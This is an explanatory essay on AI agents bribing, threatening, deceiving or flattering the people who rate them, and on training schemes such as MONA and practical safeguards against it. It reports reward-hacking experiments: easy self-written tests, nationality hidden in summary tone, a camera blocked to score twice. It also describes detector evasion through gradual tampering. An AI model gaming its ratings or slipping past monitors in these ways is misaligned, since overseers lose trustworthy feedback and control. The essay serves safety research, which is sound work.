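Uesato and colleagues explain decoupling by comparing it with a simpler scheme that they consider impractical. In that scheme, the agent describes a proposed action, and a supervisor scores the description before the agent acts. A payment can't influence its own score because the supervisor gives the score before the payment is made.

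Even when raters score a proposal before it is carried out, a payment can still influence the score if the rater expects it. A rater who reads "Transfer $20 to the rater" and wants the money has a reason to approve. Scoring in advance therefore protects against gifts that win gratitude after they arrive and against changes to the rating form or record, but not against inducements that the rater can read about in the proposal.

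*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea for tasks with several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) credits it only with the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if their steps look sensible to the overseer.

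Suppose a favor delays the task, which loses the agent one star now, but inclines the rater to add two stars to her next score. Ordinary training counts the favor as a net gain of one star. MONA counts it as a loss of one star, unless the overseer approves of the favor. The paper proves more generally that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present reward and approval, but not later ones.

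Its experiments each gave an agent a way to prepare a better score in advance:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and received a score for passing its own tests. With ordinary training it learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy. The MONA version earned a lower measured score but produced better code, as judged by separate high-quality tests.
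- A language model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA it did not.
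- An agent on a grid earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then scored twice. The MONA agent pushed one box in and stopped.

Easy tests are the closest of these to a bribe because the agent acts early to make a later evaluation easier. None of the experiments involved a human rater or an offer.

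The protection also depends on when the overseer judges the action. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the job, and the hidden signals came back. So an overseer who waits to see how an action turns out may receive the favor before she rates it.

MONA doesn't remove hacks that take a single step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give sycophancy as an example and say the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. Offering a bribe in the rated text also takes only one step. They also consider letting the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it, but warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely. The agent could easily include a bribe in its explanation.

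| Method | Favor delivered before an unrelated score | Offer contained in the text being rated |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | Not reinforced, if it raises all scores alike | Reinforced |
| MONA | Not reinforced, if the overseer sees no merit in it | Reinforced |

The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems and would increase monitoring first. An agent that learns only strategies its overseer understands will also miss good strategies that she doesn't understand.

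### Correcting for a bribe that has already happened

An agent could also learn to discount bought scores. Under what Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the agent tries to satisfy the user's actual preferences and treats her feedback as evidence about them. The agent then gains nothing from a bribe, because a bought 5 is weak evidence of what she wants. Under their assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative.

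But the agent needs an accurate model of how feedback relates to preferences. It never observes preferences directly, so it can't learn this model from its own data, and the designer has to supply it. *Human Control* (2023) illustrates the risk with a person who prefers option 0, 1 or 2. In one version, manipulation makes the person report the next number up, or 0 if they prefer 2, without changing their preference. An agent that considers this version more likely manipulates the person and then reverses the shift. If the person reports accurately despite the manipulation, reversing the shift makes the agent pick the wrong option every time.

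Subtracting the effect of a bribe carries the same risk. A developer who knows about an offer of 4 per star could take 2 off the score. If the rater had refused the money and given an honest 3, the corrected score would be 1.

### Protecting the belief and protecting the report

Most practical safeguards change rating conditions rather than the training objective. Some help the rater judge quality accurately, and others help her report that judgment honestly.

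In the worked example, a perfectly informed rater would recognize the lie but still notice better work, so the gains from better work, the lie and the payment would be 1, 0 and 2. If instead no payment could reach her, they would be 1, 2 and 0. With both measures, they would be 1, 0 and 0. These measures avoid the problem with path-specific objectives because they leave the rater free to respond to real improvements.

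| Measure | Protects | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Better-informed raters | Belief | A genuine bribe or threat |
| Debate between AI systems | Belief | A genuine bribe or threat to the judge |
| Lie detection | Belief | Sincere offers, threats and praise |
| Private scores | Report | Lies, gratitude, sympathy |
| Fixed pay | Report | Lies, and payments from the agent itself |
| No contact between agent and rater | Report, and partly belief | Anything inside the work |
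| Independent re-rating | Both | Influence that reaches every rater |

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's errors. But telling a judge about a bribe she has accepted gives her no new information. Debate might still deter bribery if a developer reads the transcript, because the losing system would gain by pointing out the offer. If both systems can pay, though, the judge may favor whichever pays more.

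More knowledge also helps only if the people who have it want to use it as the developer intends. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well a loan decision will score. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in the summary and predict a high score without mentioning the problem, because they earn money by predicting the score correctly.

A lie detector looks for statements that the agent treats as false. It could catch a bluffed threat or a promise the agent doesn't mean to keep, but not a sincere offer, which contains no lie. Training against the detector may push the agent from lying to honest bribery, much as Williams and colleagues' model went from lying about bookings to discouraging them.

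Detectors also weaken when an agent trains against them. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, the detector caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that had done so learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. A bribe detector could fail in the same way if the agent learned to make its offers vague enough to resemble ordinary courtesy.

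Private scores work against bribery for the same reason that secret ballots work against vote buying. If the agent can't learn what score the rater gave, it can't make payment depend on that score, so she can take the money and still give an honest low score. The evidence from eBay and the freelance market suggests that privacy also reduces the fear of retaliation. Privacy does less to prevent bias from gratitude for an unconditional gift or from reluctance to harm the one being rated. An agent that works with the same person for weeks may also be able to guess her scores from her behavior.

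Under fixed pay, the rater's employer pays her the same whatever score she gives. This removes any temptation the employer has created, but the agent can still offer her a bribe, and fixed pay doesn't reward her for taking care. The employer could instead pay a bonus for scores that a later check confirms. If the bonus made her care twice as much about accuracy, the rule would become r = b + t/4, and the bribe of 4 would add one star instead of two.

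Keeping the agent away from the rater addresses the widest range of strategies. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) suggests that someone other than the user could evaluate a system's behavior. An evaluator who reads the conversation afterwards gets nothing from a favor promised to the user, and she can judge flattery that wasn't aimed at her. However, she may know less than the user about whether the help was useful. The agent can also address an offer to whoever reads the transcript, so the developer would have to remove such passages first or tell evaluators to report them.

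None of these measures protects a score after the rater has submitted it. To protect stored scores, developers have to keep the agent from changing them and compare them with separate copies.

### Rating the work again

A second rater who was not offered a bribe can reveal that the first one was. If the first rater gives a 4 and the second gives a 2, something may have influenced the first. A lie can produce the same gap, provided the second rater has better information or never heard the lie.

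Honest raters also disagree, so a single difference between two ratings proves little, but a consistent difference between raters who dealt with the agent and raters who did not is hard to explain by taste. To find the cause, a developer can show the rater who dealt with the agent what the other rater found and ask whether she already knew it.

Re-rating can deter bribery even when it covers only some of the work. In the worked example, a bribe gains 2 points if it goes unnoticed, and better work gains 1. Suppose developers re-rate a random fraction p of the work and replace the first score with the second. The bribe then gains 2(1 − p) on average, so they must re-rate at least half of the work for better work to gain at least as much as the bribe. If they also deduct 4 points whenever re-rating exposes a bribe, the average gain falls to 2 − 6p, and re-rating one output in six is enough.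 The same figures apply to the lie, as long as it doesn't fool the second rater.

The agent must not be able to predict which outputs developers will check, or it can limit its bribes to outputs that won't be checked. The second rater must also be independent of the first. If the offer or the lie is in the text, the second rater reads it too, and two matching ratings of 4 may make the developer more confident in a bad score.

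### The rater as a witness

Raters usually know when they have accepted a bribe or received a threat, but not when they have believed a lie. Some people might therefore expect bribery and coercion to be easier to discover than deception, because the rater can report any attempt.

The argument is strongest when an agent approaches many people. If each of 100 raters independently has a 5% chance of reporting an offer, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99%. An agent could lie to the same 100 people without any of them complaining. Raters who refuse an offer make especially good witnesses because they have nothing to hide. Scott Shambaugh, for instance, wrote publicly about the agent that had attacked him.

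By contrast, a rater who accepts a bribe shares in the gain. If she reported it, she would lose the payment and possibly her job. The economist Jean Tirole analyzed this kind of collusion in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, an employer relies on a supervisor for information about a worker, and the worker can pay the supervisor to hide what she finds. To prevent this, the employer has to make honest reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as the worker would pay for her silence.

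In the worked example, a rater who accepts 4 per star and gives a score of 4 receives 16 and suffers a discomfort of (4 − 2)² = 4, so she comes out 12 ahead. A reward for reporting the offer would have to exceed 12 plus whatever she expects to lose by admitting she considered it. A reward that large could tempt raters to invent offers or coax an agent into making them. In Tirole's model, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Secure logs of everything the agent writes could similarly guard against invented offers by letting developers confirm what a rater reports.

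A threatened rater stays silent for a different reason. She gains nothing from the arrangement and would probably like it to end, but she may fear that the agent will carry out its threat if she reports it. Developers can reduce that fear by giving her a reporting channel the agent can't read, and by cutting off the agent's access to her files before they act on the report. These protections don't give a bribed rater a reason to report, because she would still lose the money.

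Asking raters whether anyone has tried to influence them would uncover some bribes and threats, but it would miss much of the influence that raters don't recognize. A tired rater may remember only that she had a long day, and a flattered one, like the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, may not notice any bias to report.
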